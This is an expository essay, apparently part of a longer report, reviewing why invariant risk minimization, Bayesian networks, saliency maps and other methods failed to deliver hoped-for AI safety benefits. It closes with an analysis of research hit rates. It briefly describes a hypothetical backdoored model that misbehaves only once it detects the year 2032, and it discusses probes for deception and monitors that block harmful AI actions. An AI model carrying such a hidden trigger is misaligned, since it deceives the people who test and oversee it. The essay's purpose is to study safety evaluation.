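The first group was there before training, and its eigenvectors already matched waves in the two numbers being added. The researchers took this as a sign that the network's use of waves might have been predictable from the starting kernel. It is also a reason for caution, because saliency maps and sparse autoencoders readily produce convincing results for random networks. The second group is better evidence of learning, since it was missing from the untrained network.

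In both experiments, it helped that the researchers already knew the true features. They rescaled the first network's eigenvectors according to each feature's importance, and rotated the second network's eigenvectors using the symmetries of addition. They planned to try small transformers next, where nobody has a complete list of the true features to check against.

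## Invariant prediction and Bayesian uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs

Engineers may be able to influence which rule a network learns even if they cannot predict it. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is meant to steer training away from rules that rely on spurious correlations. Bayesian neural networks are meant to show when several rules fit the training data but disagree about a new input, so that a person can take over.

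### Who expected these methods to help

An early case for Bayesian methods came from research on self-driving cars. A car's software is a chain of components from the sensors to the steering, so a mistake in one affects all the later ones. In 2017, McAllister, Gal and colleagues argued in *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that cars would be safer if each component estimated its own uncertainty and passed it on. For example, a planner that receives "probably sky, possibly a white lorry" instead of just "sky" can brake in case the lorry is there.

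In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues likewise described robustness to distribution shift as necessary for safe deployment. They hoped reliable confidence estimates would let a system withhold a decision when its confidence was low. By then Christiano had dropped Bayesian networks from his list of promising techniques.

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) introduced IRM in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. They suggested fairness and reinforcement learning as possible applications, but not AI safety. A year later, two of them did expect models that ignore spurious correlations to be safer, with applications such as transport and healthcare in mind.

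Krueger's doctoral thesis at Montreal, *AI Alignment and Generalization in Deep Learning* (2021), gives the fullest argument that both kinds of method matter for alignment. Krueger, who had co-written the 2020 report on which Critch based his scores, was more hopeful about out-of-distribution research than Critch was. He argued that a system can match people on familiar data while using very different concepts, and that its behaviour in new situations can reveal this.

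Krueger saw two uses for Bayesian uncertainty. A system that is uncertain about what to do could fall back on a safe default, such as asking a person. It could also use its uncertainty to choose the most informative questions to ask people. He doubted that the safe default could be reliable enough, since a single undetected error might lead to human extinction. Choosing informative questions is less risky, but he noted that it was still hard to do better than choosing them at random.

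He also argued that recognising one's limits should be easier than acting well, because whether a system is competent to make a decision is one bit of information, while the right decision may take many bits to specify.

The thesis dates from December 2021, after most of the tests described below, so it is not a forecast that they refuted. It also shows that some of this research was aimed at safety. Krueger took up Bayesian deep learning because he wanted AI agents to be able to determine when human feedback was worth the effort of getting it.

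### How invariant risk minimization works

Arjovsky and colleagues begin with the example of a network trained on photos of cows in green pastures and camels in deserts. It may learn to label green landscapes as cows, and then misclassify a cow at the beach. Suppose the photos come from two countries, and the share of cows in pastures is 80% in one and 90% in the other. Unlike the link between grass and cows, the link between a cow's shape and the label is the same in both countries. Engineers normally mix the photos together, which discards this information.

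IRM therefore keeps the data in separate groups, called environments. It splits the model into a representation $\Phi$, which extracts features from the input, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into an answer. If $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, the goal is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi) \quad \text{such that } w \text{ is the best classifier for } \Phi \text{ in every environment}$$

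If the features include grass, the best classifier should give grass more weight in the second country than in the first. No single classifier would then be best in both countries, so the condition rules out grass as a feature.

Solving this exactly is very hard, because checking the condition requires finding the best classifier for every candidate representation. The practical version fixes the classifier as multiplication by 1 and adds a penalty:

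$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\, \big\|\nabla_{w}\, R^e(w\,\Phi)\big|_{w=1}\big\|^2 \Big]$$

The gradient measures whether making all the scores slightly larger or smaller would reduce the loss in that environment. It is zero in every environment if the model's confidence is right in each. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty, and $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary training.

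### The coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on MNIST's handwritten digits. The network had to tell 0–4 from 5–9, but they flipped a random quarter of the labels, so a rule based on shape could be right at most 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green so that the colour matched the label for 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment.

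| Method | Accuracy in training | Accuracy at test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule based on shape | 75% | 75% |

The ordinary network relied on colour and did far worse than chance on the test data. IRM came close to the accuracy of the network trained without colour, although its training did not specify which feature to ignore.

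A short calculation shows how the penalty achieves this. In the combined training data, colour is right 85% of the time, so a rule that uses only colour should be 85% confident. That is too confident for the first environment and not confident enough for the second. If $s$ is the score that corresponds to 85% confidence, and colour is right with probability $p_e$ in environment $e$, the gradient in the penalty is

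$$s\,(0.85 - p_e), \qquad s = \ln\frac{0.85}{0.15} \approx 1.73$$

The gradient is 0.087 in the first environment and −0.087 in the second, so the penalty is about $0.015\,\lambda$. A shape rule with 75% confidence has no penalty, since shape is equally reliable in both environments. But its total loss before the penalty is 0.28 higher, so the shape rule beats this colour rule only if $\lambda$ is above about 19.

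The developer must choose $\lambda$, and test accuracy on the training environments is a bad guide, because it favours colour by 85% to 75%.

In 2020, Krueger and colleagues proposed a related method, risk extrapolation, which penalises differences in loss between environments. The colour rule is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment and 10% in the other, while the shape rule is wrong 25% of the time in both. If the penalty is large enough, this method therefore also favours shape.

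### How many environments IRM needs

The success with two environments was encouraging because Arjovsky and colleagues' theory for linear models required many more. They had no theorem for nonlinear models, but hoped that two environments would often be enough in practice.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed a simple model of the problem. Each input mixes stable features, whose relationship to the label never changes, with $d_e$ unstable ones, whose relationship to the label depends on the environment. Each feature follows a bell curve whose centre depends on the label. The analysis assumes unlimited data from every environment, so any failure would be due to the objective and not to a small sample.

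"The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization" proves that, for linear models, IRM finds the right rule if the number of training environments is greater than $d_e$, the dimension of the unstable features. With $d_e$ environments or fewer, IRM finds a rule that relies on those features.

To see why, suppose X-rays from two hospitals have two unstable features, brightness and the size of a tag. For sick patients, each feature is centred on the number in the table, and for healthy patients it is centred on minus that number, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases.

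| Feature | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudiness (stable) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Brightness | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Tag size | 3 | 1 | −3 |
| Brightness plus tag size | 4 | 4 | −4 |

Neither brightness nor tag size is stable, but their sum has exactly the same relationship to the label in hospitals 1 and 2, so it passes IRM's test. If the two features vary independently, the sum is right 99.8% of the time in those hospitals, compared with 97.7% for cloudiness, but it is wrong 99.8% of the time at hospital 3. Adding a third training hospital where the centres were 2 and 1 would have shown that the sum is unstable, because no combination of the two features has the same relationship to the label in all three training hospitals.

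Real X-rays have far more than two unstable features. Zech and colleagues found that most regions of an image were each enough on their own to identify the hospital it came from. If 50 such features vary independently, a developer would need data from at least 51 hospitals.

The result for nonlinear models is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that some model satisfies the penalised objective almost perfectly and behaves like the right rule on nearly all training data, yet relies on unstable features wherever the test data is different enough. If the unstable correlations are reversed at test, its accuracy is almost zero. The theorem does not show that training would find this model, but the model's existence means that a low penalty is no evidence of safety in a new environment, which is the only place a developer needs the method. Rosenfeld and colleagues extended all of these results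 to several later variants, including risk extrapolation.

### A comparison with ordinary training

By 2020, researchers had claimed that many methods besides IRM helped models generalize to new environments, but they had tested these methods on different data with different networks. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight of the methods with ordinary training under the same conditions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had both helped invent IRM, so they had no reason to want it to fail.

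The DomainBed test suite contains seven image collections, each divided into several domains. One collection, for example, shows the same kinds of objects in photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Researchers trained networks on all domains but one, tested them on the one left out, and repeated this for every domain. They trained 45,900 networks for the whole comparison.

They also treated the choice of settings, such as $\lambda$, as part of each method. A developer can choose settings that do well on held-back examples from the training domains, or on one domain left out of training. Choosing them by accuracy on the test domain would be cheating in practice, but it shows what a method could achieve with the best settings.

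| How they chose the settings | Coloured digits, ordinary training | Coloured digits, IRM | All seven collections, ordinary training | All seven collections, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| A left-out training domain | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Examples from the test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

IRM's large advantage on the coloured digits appeared only when the settings were chosen using the test domain. Even then, IRM averaged 1.8 points below ordinary training on the other six datasets. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point overall, however the settings were chosen.

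Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also compared ordinary training with the best published results on four of the collections, and ordinary training did better on all four. On the collection with cartoons and sketches, for example, it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. They attribute this mainly to a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation (training on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of each image). They point out that competing methods might also gain from these techniques. But a method meant to solve distribution shift should have had some advantage under equal conditions.

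The fairest objection is that the benchmark may be unsuitable. It isn't clear why a network trained only on photos should recognise cartoons, and an engineer who needed this could label some cartoons. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz raise this objection themselves and suggest medical images from different hospitals as a better test. The nine methods may also have tied because they were all as good as the data allowed. For a safety team, however, the coloured digits are the most relevant case, because they were designed to have a spurious correlation stronger than the real one, and IRM needed information there that the team would not have.

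Other experiments gave similar results. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tried IRM on a different set of coloured digits, using the inventors' own code. The data was divided into environments in two ways, and IRM did no better than ordinary training with either, although training on grey digits worked perfectly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reversed the original task, making colour the reliable feature and shape the unreliable one. The practical version of IRM failed more clearly on this task than on the original. Krueger's thesis reports that risk extrapolation, IRM and ordinary training perform about equally well on the DomainBed collections.

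*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) offers one explanation: the penalties make models fit their training data less well and so do worse everywhere. It proposes reducing the penalty only as far as possible without raising the training loss. This may help on ordinary datasets, but it seems to rule out the remedy that worked on the coloured digits, where IRM had to give up 17 points of training accuracy to stop using colour.

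### Averaging over many networks

A Bayesian neural network does not have to find the right rule during training. Like a PAC-Bayes bound, it starts with a prior, here a distribution $p(\theta)$ over all possible weights. The training data $D$ makes some weights more plausible than others, and Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior:

$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)$$

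To predict the label $y$ of a new input $x$, one averages the predictions of all possible networks, weighted by their posterior probability:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta$$

Suppose half of the posterior probability is on networks that rely on cloudy lungs and half on networks that rely on the hospital tag. For a patient with clear lungs and a tag, the first kind might put the probability of pneumonia at 2% and the second at 98%. The average is 50%, so the hospital should ask a doctor. A single network would have given either 2% or 98%.

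This works only if both rules keep a reasonable share of the probability. If nearly all of it goes to networks that rely on the tag, the averaged prediction is confident and wrong.

Nobody can calculate the integral for a real network, so researchers approximate it with a limited number of networks. Variational inference gives each weight its own bell curve, adjusts the curves' centres and widths during training, and draws sample networks from those curves.

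Dropout, a common training technique, switches off randomly chosen units at each step. If engineers leave it on when the network is in use and run the same input many times, the spread of the answers gives an estimate of uncertainty. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall explain that this estimate is reliable only if someone tunes the share of units to switch off. Tuning by trial and error takes too much computation for large models, so they proposed a form of dropout that avoids it.

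A deep ensemble is simpler. Engineers train several ordinary networks from different random starting weights and average their predictions.

### Confidence under distribution shift

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. Researchers often measure this by sorting $N$ predictions into groups $B_s$ of similar confidence and averaging the gaps:

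$$\text{ECE} = \sum_s \frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_s) - \text{confidence}(B_s)\big|$$

If a model is 95% confident on every image but right on only 70%, its expected calibration error is 0.25. A model can have a low calibration error without being useful. For example, one that gives every patient the average risk of pneumonia is perfectly calibrated but does not help a doctor identify which patients are at higher risk.

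Ovadia and colleagues tested whether good calibration persists under distribution shift. They trained image networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of severity. They also tested models on newsgroup posts about unfamiliar subjects and on a set of 37 million online advertisements with some of the information scrambled.

Every method became less accurate and worse calibrated as the shift increased. Good calibration on familiar data did not reliably predict good calibration after the shift. This was clearest for temperature scaling, a popular non-Bayesian method that uses held-back examples to adjust a finished model's confidence. It worked well on familiar images and small shifts, but its calibration error rose sharply with larger shifts. On the advertisements, it did worse than no correction.

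Ensembles were the best method overall, with the highest accuracy on distorted images and the lowest calibration error when the distortion was severe. Most of the benefit came from the first five networks. A single network with twice as many filters was no better than the original, so the gain came from combining separate networks and not just from size.

Variational inference was the best method under distribution shift on MNIST, but it was hard to get working on ImageNet or text, so a safety method's success on a small problem may not carry over to harder ones. Ovadia and colleagues also gave the MNIST networks images that were not digits, and most methods still classified them with high confidence.

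### More exact inference, worse results

These failures had an obvious possible excuse. Dropout and variational inference are crude approximations, so perhaps the true Bayesian average would do better.

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) tested this in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which produces samples from the true posterior over a network's weights if it runs for long enough. They did not intend it as a practical method, and ran it on 512 specialised processors for a 20-layer image network. The CIFAR-10 experiment produced 720 sample networks and took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data.

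The near-exact Bayesian average was more accurate than an ensemble of 50 networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, but it was the worst of five methods on distorted images. Under severe distortion, even a single ordinary network was more accurate. The Bayesian average was somewhat better than the ensemble at recognising photos of house numbers as unfamiliar, with an AUC of 0.88 against 0.85, but a specialised detector reached 0.99.

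Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, found why Bayesian model averaging can do poorly when test inputs differ from the training data. In MNIST, the corner pixels are always black (zero), so the training data contains no information about the weights attached to them, and the posterior for those weights is the same as the prior. Each sampled network therefore has random values for these weights, and they affect its predictions when noise makes the corner pixels nonzero at test time.

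Averaging over networks does not remove the effect. Suppose each of these weights has a standard deviation of 0.1, and noise sets 100 of the black pixels to 1. In each sampled network, this adds a random number with a standard deviation of $0.1 \times \sqrt{100} = 1$ to a unit's input. These numbers average to zero over many networks, but a ReLU turns the negative ones into zero, so a unit whose input would otherwise be zero outputs 0.4 on average.

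Ordinary training avoids the problem almost by accident, because its usual penalty on large weights pushes any weight that does not help towards zero, so the network ignores the corners. An ensemble of networks trained this way avoids the problem too.

Black pixels are the simplest case of a problem that arises whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is zero throughout the training data. It can greatly reduce accuracy. On the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, the near-exact Bayesian average got 44% right and a single ordinary network got 69%, although the Bayesian average was more than five percentage points better on undistorted images. On MNIST digits with added fog, one Bayesian network did no better than guessing, while an ensemble stayed above 90%.

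The Bayesian calculation was correct in a sense, because the data gave no information about those weights and the posterior reflected that. The problem was the prior, which researchers had chosen largely for convenience. Izmailov and colleagues designed a new prior that keeps weights small in directions where the training images do not vary, and it made the networks more robust. A second prior, which limits the sum of the weights, helped further against distortions that make pixels brighter or darker on average. Both priors rely on knowledge of how the inputs might change, which a developer may not have for a truly unfamiliar situation.

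These results also weaken the original argument for using Bayesian methods. People had trusted low-compute approximations under distribution shift because they seemed close to exact Bayesian inference. In these experiments, the approximations were more robust partly because they differed from it.

### What researchers still use

Deep ensembles are the most practical of these methods still in use. A hospital could train five X-ray networks and send the images they disagree about to a doctor, and experiments suggest that this would catch more errors than relying on the confidence of a single network. But if all five learned to look for a tag in the image instead of signs of disease, they would agree even when they were wrong, and those images would not be sent to the doctor.

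The test suites have lasted too. The distorted images that Ovadia's and Izmailov's teams used come from a 2019 benchmark by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich, and DomainBed gave later researchers a common way to compare new methods with well-tuned ordinary training. Such a suite can show that a method fails on known kinds of shift, but a good score is weaker evidence that it works, because a real system may meet shifts that the suite leaves out. Krueger credits Hendrycks with helping to start this area of research, and describes such efforts as a way for safety-minded people to influence what a new field works on.

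Scientist AI is the most ambitious current attempt to build on Bayesian ideas. It is a project of LawZero, the non-profit founded by the deep learning researcher Yoshua Bengio. In Bengio's proposal, the system would weigh many explanations of its data by their posterior probability, instead of acting on the one that fits best. It could then estimate the probability that another AI system's planned action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was too high.

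The British government's AI Security Institute is supporting the project through an international fund of £27 million, according to its announcement *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The announcement describes a system that tracks the source and trustworthiness of its information. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Training is meant to minimize the checker's tendency to pursue goals of its own.

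The announcement does not mention Bayesian inference and reports no results, so it is not evidence that the Bayesian part works. A prior over explanations written in words would avoid the problem with black pixels. The more general difficulty seems likely to remain, because when the data fit several explanations equally well, the system's estimate of the risk depends on the prior its designers chose.

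The experiments with IRM and Bayesian networks provide little direct evidence about today's large language models. The largest image networks tested had about 25 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a large language model. Both methods are also hard to use at that scale. IRM needs data divided into more environments than there are unstable features, and text from the internet isn't divided that way. Near-exact Bayesian inference was barely possible for a 20-layer network. Even an ensemble of five models would make the most expensive part of building a language model about five times as expensive, unless the models shared most of their training, in which case they would probably also share many of their mistakes.

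## What the failures have in common and where they differ

Researchers found the main weaknesses of invariant risk minimization within a year. Saliency maps were in use for five years before the randomization tests appeared. Invariant risk minimization and Bayesian networks have separate rows in the table because they failed for different reasons.

| Case | What people expected | Assumption that failed | What exposed it | Years from proposal to test | What survived |
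|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | A view of what a model based its answer on | A map that looks sensible shows the model's reasons | Randomization tests by Adebayo and colleagues | 5 (2013–2018) | Randomization as a routine check; gradient estimates for internal units |
| Generalization bounds | A useful cap on errors with new inputs | Some simple measure of a network's size keeps the cap low | Training on random labels; bounds that grew with more data | Decades for classical bounds (to 2016); 3 for their successors (2016–2019) | Informative bounds for compressible networks |
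| Neural tangent kernel | A prediction of which rule a network will learn | Features hardly change in training | Comparison of error curves by Vyas and colleagues | 4 (2018–2022) | Learning-rate transfer (μP); data attribution |
| Invariant risk minimization | Models that ignore spurious correlations | A few environments are enough to identify them | A theorem by Rosenfeld and colleagues; the DomainBed comparison | 1 (2019–2020) | DomainBed as a test suite |
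| Bayesian networks | Low confidence on unfamiliar inputs | The prior is sensible where the data is silent | Near-exact inference by Izmailov and colleagues | 4 (2017–2021) | Deep ensembles as a practical substitute |

The starting dates are partly a matter of choice. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) is a clear starting point for saliency maps, but the table counts Bayesian networks from the 2017 argument about self-driving cars, and the networks are older than that.

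The difficulty of testing explains only some of the delays. Near-exact Bayesian inference took so much computation that few teams could have tried it much earlier. But the weight test for saliency maps only requires resetting a network's weights and computing the maps again, which researchers could have done in 2013.

### How far each explanation reaches

The obvious explanation for the failure of saliency maps is that nobody could check whether they were correct. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan described this problem in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced integrated gradients. They could think of no experiment that would reliably show, when a map highlights the grass behind a cow, whether the network relies on the grass or the map is wrong.

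They therefore chose their method by axioms, but a method can satisfy every axiom and still not answer a user's question about the model. One axiom, sensitivity, requires a nonzero score for a feature if an input differs from the baseline only in that feature and the model's outputs differ too. Plain gradients violate this axiom and integrated gradients satisfy it, yet plain gradients later passed the randomization tests while integrated gradients got mixed results. Two other axioms on their list, completeness and linearity, later became the premises of the impossibility theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues.

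The missing ground truth explains why the problems went unnoticed for so long, but not why the maps failed. When experiments supplied a ground truth by planting faults, people still missed the faults they did not already suspect. The explanation also does not fit the other cases, because anyone can use a test set to measure how loose a generalization bound is, or train a network and compare it with its kernel.

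Generalization bounds failed safety because they concern averages. Nagarajan and Kolter listed five things a good bound should do:

- be small
- depend on width and depth as the true gap does
- apply to the network as trained, without modification
- grow as more of the training labels are random
- shrink with more data as fast as the true gap does

They knew of no bound that did all five. Even one that did would cap only the average error on the training distribution. But the failures that decide whether a system is safe are often too rare to appear in any practical test set, as Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*.

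Measures of calibration have the same weakness, since they average over many predictions. Future theory may have it too. Simon and colleagues describe the emerging theory of deep learning as favouring accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds.

The neural tangent kernel comes from a limit that makes training solvable by removing feature learning, which is much of what people wanted to understand. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) showed that scaling up the output also removes feature learning from almost any model, as long as the output starts near zero.

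For example, take a model with one weight, $h(w) = w^2 - 1$, which starts at $w = 1$ and has to reach an output of 1. The weight must grow to 1.41, which raises the slope of $h$ by 41%. If we train $100\,h(w)$ instead, the weight only has to reach 1.005, and the slope rises by 0.5%. The second model is practically a straight line over that range, so its training is easy to solve, but only because almost nothing inside it changes.

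When Chizat and colleagues pushed standard convolutional networks into this regime, the networks did no better than some classical linear methods. The informative bound for GPT-2 involved a similar trade-off, because it covered only a heavily compressed model.

The availability of a simpler method that worked at least as well explains more of the cases than any other factor. Invariant risk minimization lost its advantage when researchers compared it with well-tuned ordinary training. Held-out examples usually give a tighter guarantee than a generalization bound, and ensembles of ordinary networks coped better with distorted images than near-exact Bayesian inference. Even the kernel has a simple alternative, which is to train the network and test it.

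Losing to a baseline shows that a method adds nothing, but it doesn't explain why. The best available explanation for invariant risk minimization's failure is that the method needs more environments than there are unstable features.

### Which failures a better method could repair

Some methods do not do what people claim. Others work as claimed, but safety requires something else. Still others work only under conditions that real systems do not meet.

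A single line of research can contain more than one of these failures. Guided backpropagation is broken as an explanation of why a network chose one class over another. Integrated gradients guarantees that its scores add up to the change in output, but that doesn't tell an auditor whether the model relies on the hospital tag. The practical version of invariant risk minimization is broken, since a model can satisfy its objective almost perfectly and still rely on unstable features. The exact version works for linear models, but only with enough environments.

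A better method can replace a broken one and serve the same purpose. For example, Grad-CAM produces maps that depend much more on the network's weights than those from guided backpropagation.

No improvement of this kind can rescue a guarantee about the wrong thing. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Let model $A$ be safe, and let model $B$ be identical to it except on inputs from 2032. The training distribution contains no such inputs, so the two models have exactly the same average error:

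$$L_D(A) = L_D(B)$$

If the inputs that reveal the difference between the two models never occur in training, a perfect bound would give the same number for both, and more data from the same distribution would not help. If those inputs occur in training with probability $q$, the models' average errors differ by at most $q$. With $q$ at one in a billion, the bound would have to be accurate to nine decimal places to distinguish the models. In use, those inputs might make up 1% of the total, and Hilton warns that distribution shift can make rare failures much more likely.

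The remedy is to promise something else. Schwarzer and Niekum build on a method that forecasts the worst failures from the worst ones seen so far. Each test input gets a risk score. If $S(\tau)$ is the share of inputs with a score above $\tau$, the method assumes that the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line for high scores. It fits the line to the ten highest scores and extends it to estimate $Q(n)$, the score that one input in $n$ exceeds:

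$$\log S(\tau) \approx a\tau + b, \qquad \hat Q(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

With $a = -2$ and $b = 0$, one input in 1,000 scores above 3.5 and one in 100,000 above 5.8. This forecast concerns rare failures directly, but it can be far too low if the test set misses a separate, dangerous kind of input. If three in 100,000 inputs are of this kind, a test set of 1,000 has a 97% chance of containing none, while 100,000 uses have a 95% chance of including at least one.

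Schwarzer and Niekum reduced this problem by fine-tuning the model so that its common failures better predicted its rare ones. This worked in two small experiments, one with a language model that had to keep a password secret and one with an agent that crossed a grid with hazards. But the fine-tuning tasks included the rare, dangerous kind, and nobody could supply such examples of a failure like the one in 2032.

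The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that searching for bad inputs may never cover enough of them. Hilton, who works there, therefore favours methods that examine the model's internals. His team has so far tested several of these methods on language models with one to four layers.

When a method needs conditions that real systems do not meet, researchers can extend the theory or change the system to fit it. Theorists extended the theory when they replaced the kernel limit with one that allows features to change. Whether changing the system is practical depends on what the change sacrifices or requires. Engineers could train every network in the lazy regime, where the kernel describes it well, but they would give up much of what makes deep learning useful. Zhu and colleagues gave up less, since their compressible language models kept most of their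 accuracy. Invariant risk minimization would require data from many more hospitals.

### Warning signs at the time

Many of these weaknesses were already visible when people expressed their hopes. The 2013 paper on saliency maps showed that a map could help software cut an object out of its background, which is evidence that the map finds the object but reveals little about why the network produced its output. Sundararajan and colleagues published their doubts about evaluation a year before the randomization tests, and *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) still called the same difficulty a "central impediment".

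Anyone could put the size of a large network into a classical generalization bound and get an absurd number. The theory behind invariant risk minimization required many more environments than the two in its best-known experiment.

The kernel's limits were in the original paper. Jacot and colleagues noted that their scaling greatly reduces the influence of the connection weights during training when layers are wide. A participant in the discussion of *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* later pointed out that the lack of feature learning was "right there on page 15". When *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* tried to apply the kernel to alignment in 2022, the experiments by Chizat and colleagues had been public for years.

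Warning signs are easy to find after research has failed. They would have helped predict the failure only if successful research had fewer of them.

### Word embeddings as a control

The study of word embeddings is a good comparison because it was about language and later proved useful for safety research. An embedding is the list of numbers by which a neural network represents a word. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that these lists obey a kind of arithmetic:

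$$\text{king} - \text{queen} \approx \text{man} - \text{woman}$$

In word embeddings, a concept such as gender seems to correspond to a direction, which one can add to "king" to get close to "queen". Two techniques now apply the same idea inside language models. A linear probe reads a concept from a layer's activations $h$ by computing $Wh + b$. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations to change the model's behaviour. They can find one by comparing the activations for contrasting prompts, such as "love" and "hate".

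*Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) cites the 2013 embedding arithmetic as evidence for its approach. *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models* (2025), another paper on steering, also traces the idea to early work on embeddings.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists experiments that read or changed a model's refusals, flattery, truthfulness and other safety-relevant behaviour in this way. Their methods rely on concepts having directions, so the work on embeddings counts as help. The help is modest, however, because these experiments are not yet safeguards that deployed systems depend on.

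Linear directions showed most of the same warning signs as the failures. One well-known set of embeddings solved 75% of the analogies in its original test but fewer than 30% in a larger one from 2016. Probes also have a ground-truth problem, because they can find information the model never uses. The main theorems cover only a model's last layer, but probes and steering usually work best in the middle layers.

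Comparison with random controls also weakened a finding about concept directions. One influential study reported that the directions of unrelated concepts are at right angles, as the theory predicted. Others then observed that random directions are also nearly at right angles. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions is typically only about 0.016.

Some language models represent the days of the week in a circle and numbers in a spiral, which refutes the strong claim that every concept has a single direction. These examples don't refute the weak claim that some concepts do, but Lee and colleagues complain that almost nothing could. They propose that anyone making such a claim specify the model, the layer, the concept and the data.

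Someone who judged this research in 2016 by the warning signs above might well have dismissed it, and even a direct test could have misled them. The Othello-playing model had a linear representation of the board, but it encoded which pieces belonged to the player whose turn it was, rather than which were black or white. When researchers probed the model for black and white pieces, accuracy was only 62–75%. When they probed for the current player's pieces, it rose to 99%.

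One difference from the failed cases is that researchers can test a direction by changing its strength and observing the model's output. When they strengthened the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, the model's answers turned towards the bridge. Researchers cannot control a model this way with a saliency map, although they can alter the image region it highlights, as they did with the markers on COVID-19 X-rays.

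A more important difference may be that linear directions are useful even when the theory is only partly true. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that directions can drift between layers and languages and interfere with each other, but that a partial fit is often enough for steering. A direction for refusal can work well in one layer of one model even if the model represents other concepts, such as the days of the week, as circles. A safety guarantee that holds only for some models and some inputs is much less useful, unless someone knows which ones.

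This advantage disappears when people rely on directions for a guarantee. If a team declares a model honest because its linear probes found no sign of deception, the team is assuming that a direction in the model's activations would represent deception and that the probes would have found it.

The random-label experiments of 2016 were a smaller success, and they did not depend on a theory being even partly true. Zhang and colleagues scrambled labels to study generalization. Adebayo and colleagues adapted the method to test saliency maps, which they called "an entirely different purpose". The original experiment had a clear outcome and few of the warning signs, but nothing about it in 2016 suggested that it could be used to check explanations.

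## What the failures show about the hit rate of undirected research

At least some safety researchers predicted that the methods that failed would help AI safety, while the word arithmetic of 2013 and the random-label experiments of 2016 came with no such prediction.

A hit rate is the share of research lines in a stated group that produced something safety work came to rely on. There are two groups to keep apart, the lines that people expected to help and the lines from which nobody expected anything. If people had expectations for a share $q$ of all lines, the overall hit rate is

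$$r = q\,r_{\text{expected}} + (1-q)\,r_{\text{unexpected}}$$

Suppose people expect ten of 200 lines of research to help AI safety, and four of the ten do, a rate of 40%. Of the other 190, eight also help, a rate of about 4%. Two thirds of the useful lines would then be unexpected, yet a funder would still be almost ten times as likely to pick a useful line by choosing from the ten as by choosing from the rest. Most useful discoveries can therefore be unforeseen even when foresight works.

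The failures are direct evidence only about how often research that was expected to help AI safety did help. Word embeddings and the random-label experiments helped without being expected to, but two successes show only that the hit rate for such research is above zero.

It isn't always clear which group a line of research belongs to. The inventors of invariant risk minimization did not at first suggest it for AI safety, and Critch expected much less from research of this kind than Krueger did. After a success, people also tend to remember having expected it. Only predictions written down beforehand are much use, and Critch's 2020 scores are among the few that exist.

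### Two claims that the failures weaken

These lines of research should have been favourable cases for the claim that general machine learning research reliably helps safety, because people could say in advance how they would help. A handful of failures is enough to weaken that claim, but it is little evidence against the view that such research helps occasionally.

The failures are also evidence against choosing research by its impact story, an account of the steps by which a result would lower risk. Each of these lines of research had a plausible story. But such a story can be informative even if most research that has one fails.

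Suppose that 2% of all research lines help safety. Among the lines that help, 60% had a plausible impact story beforehand, and among the rest 20% did. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a line with a story will help:

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.6}{0.02 \times 0.6 + 0.98 \times 0.2} \approx 6\%$$

A line of research without a story about how it would help safety has about a 1% chance of success, compared with 6% for a line with one. A funder who follows the stories therefore does much better than one who ignores them, but 94 out of every 100 lines they choose still fail. If that funder looked only at the failures, the stories would seem worthless.

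To find out whether a good story about how research will help safety predicts success, one would need to know how often such stories accompany successes as well as failures. Saliency maps and the other cases here are all failures, so they show only that a line of research with a good story can fail.

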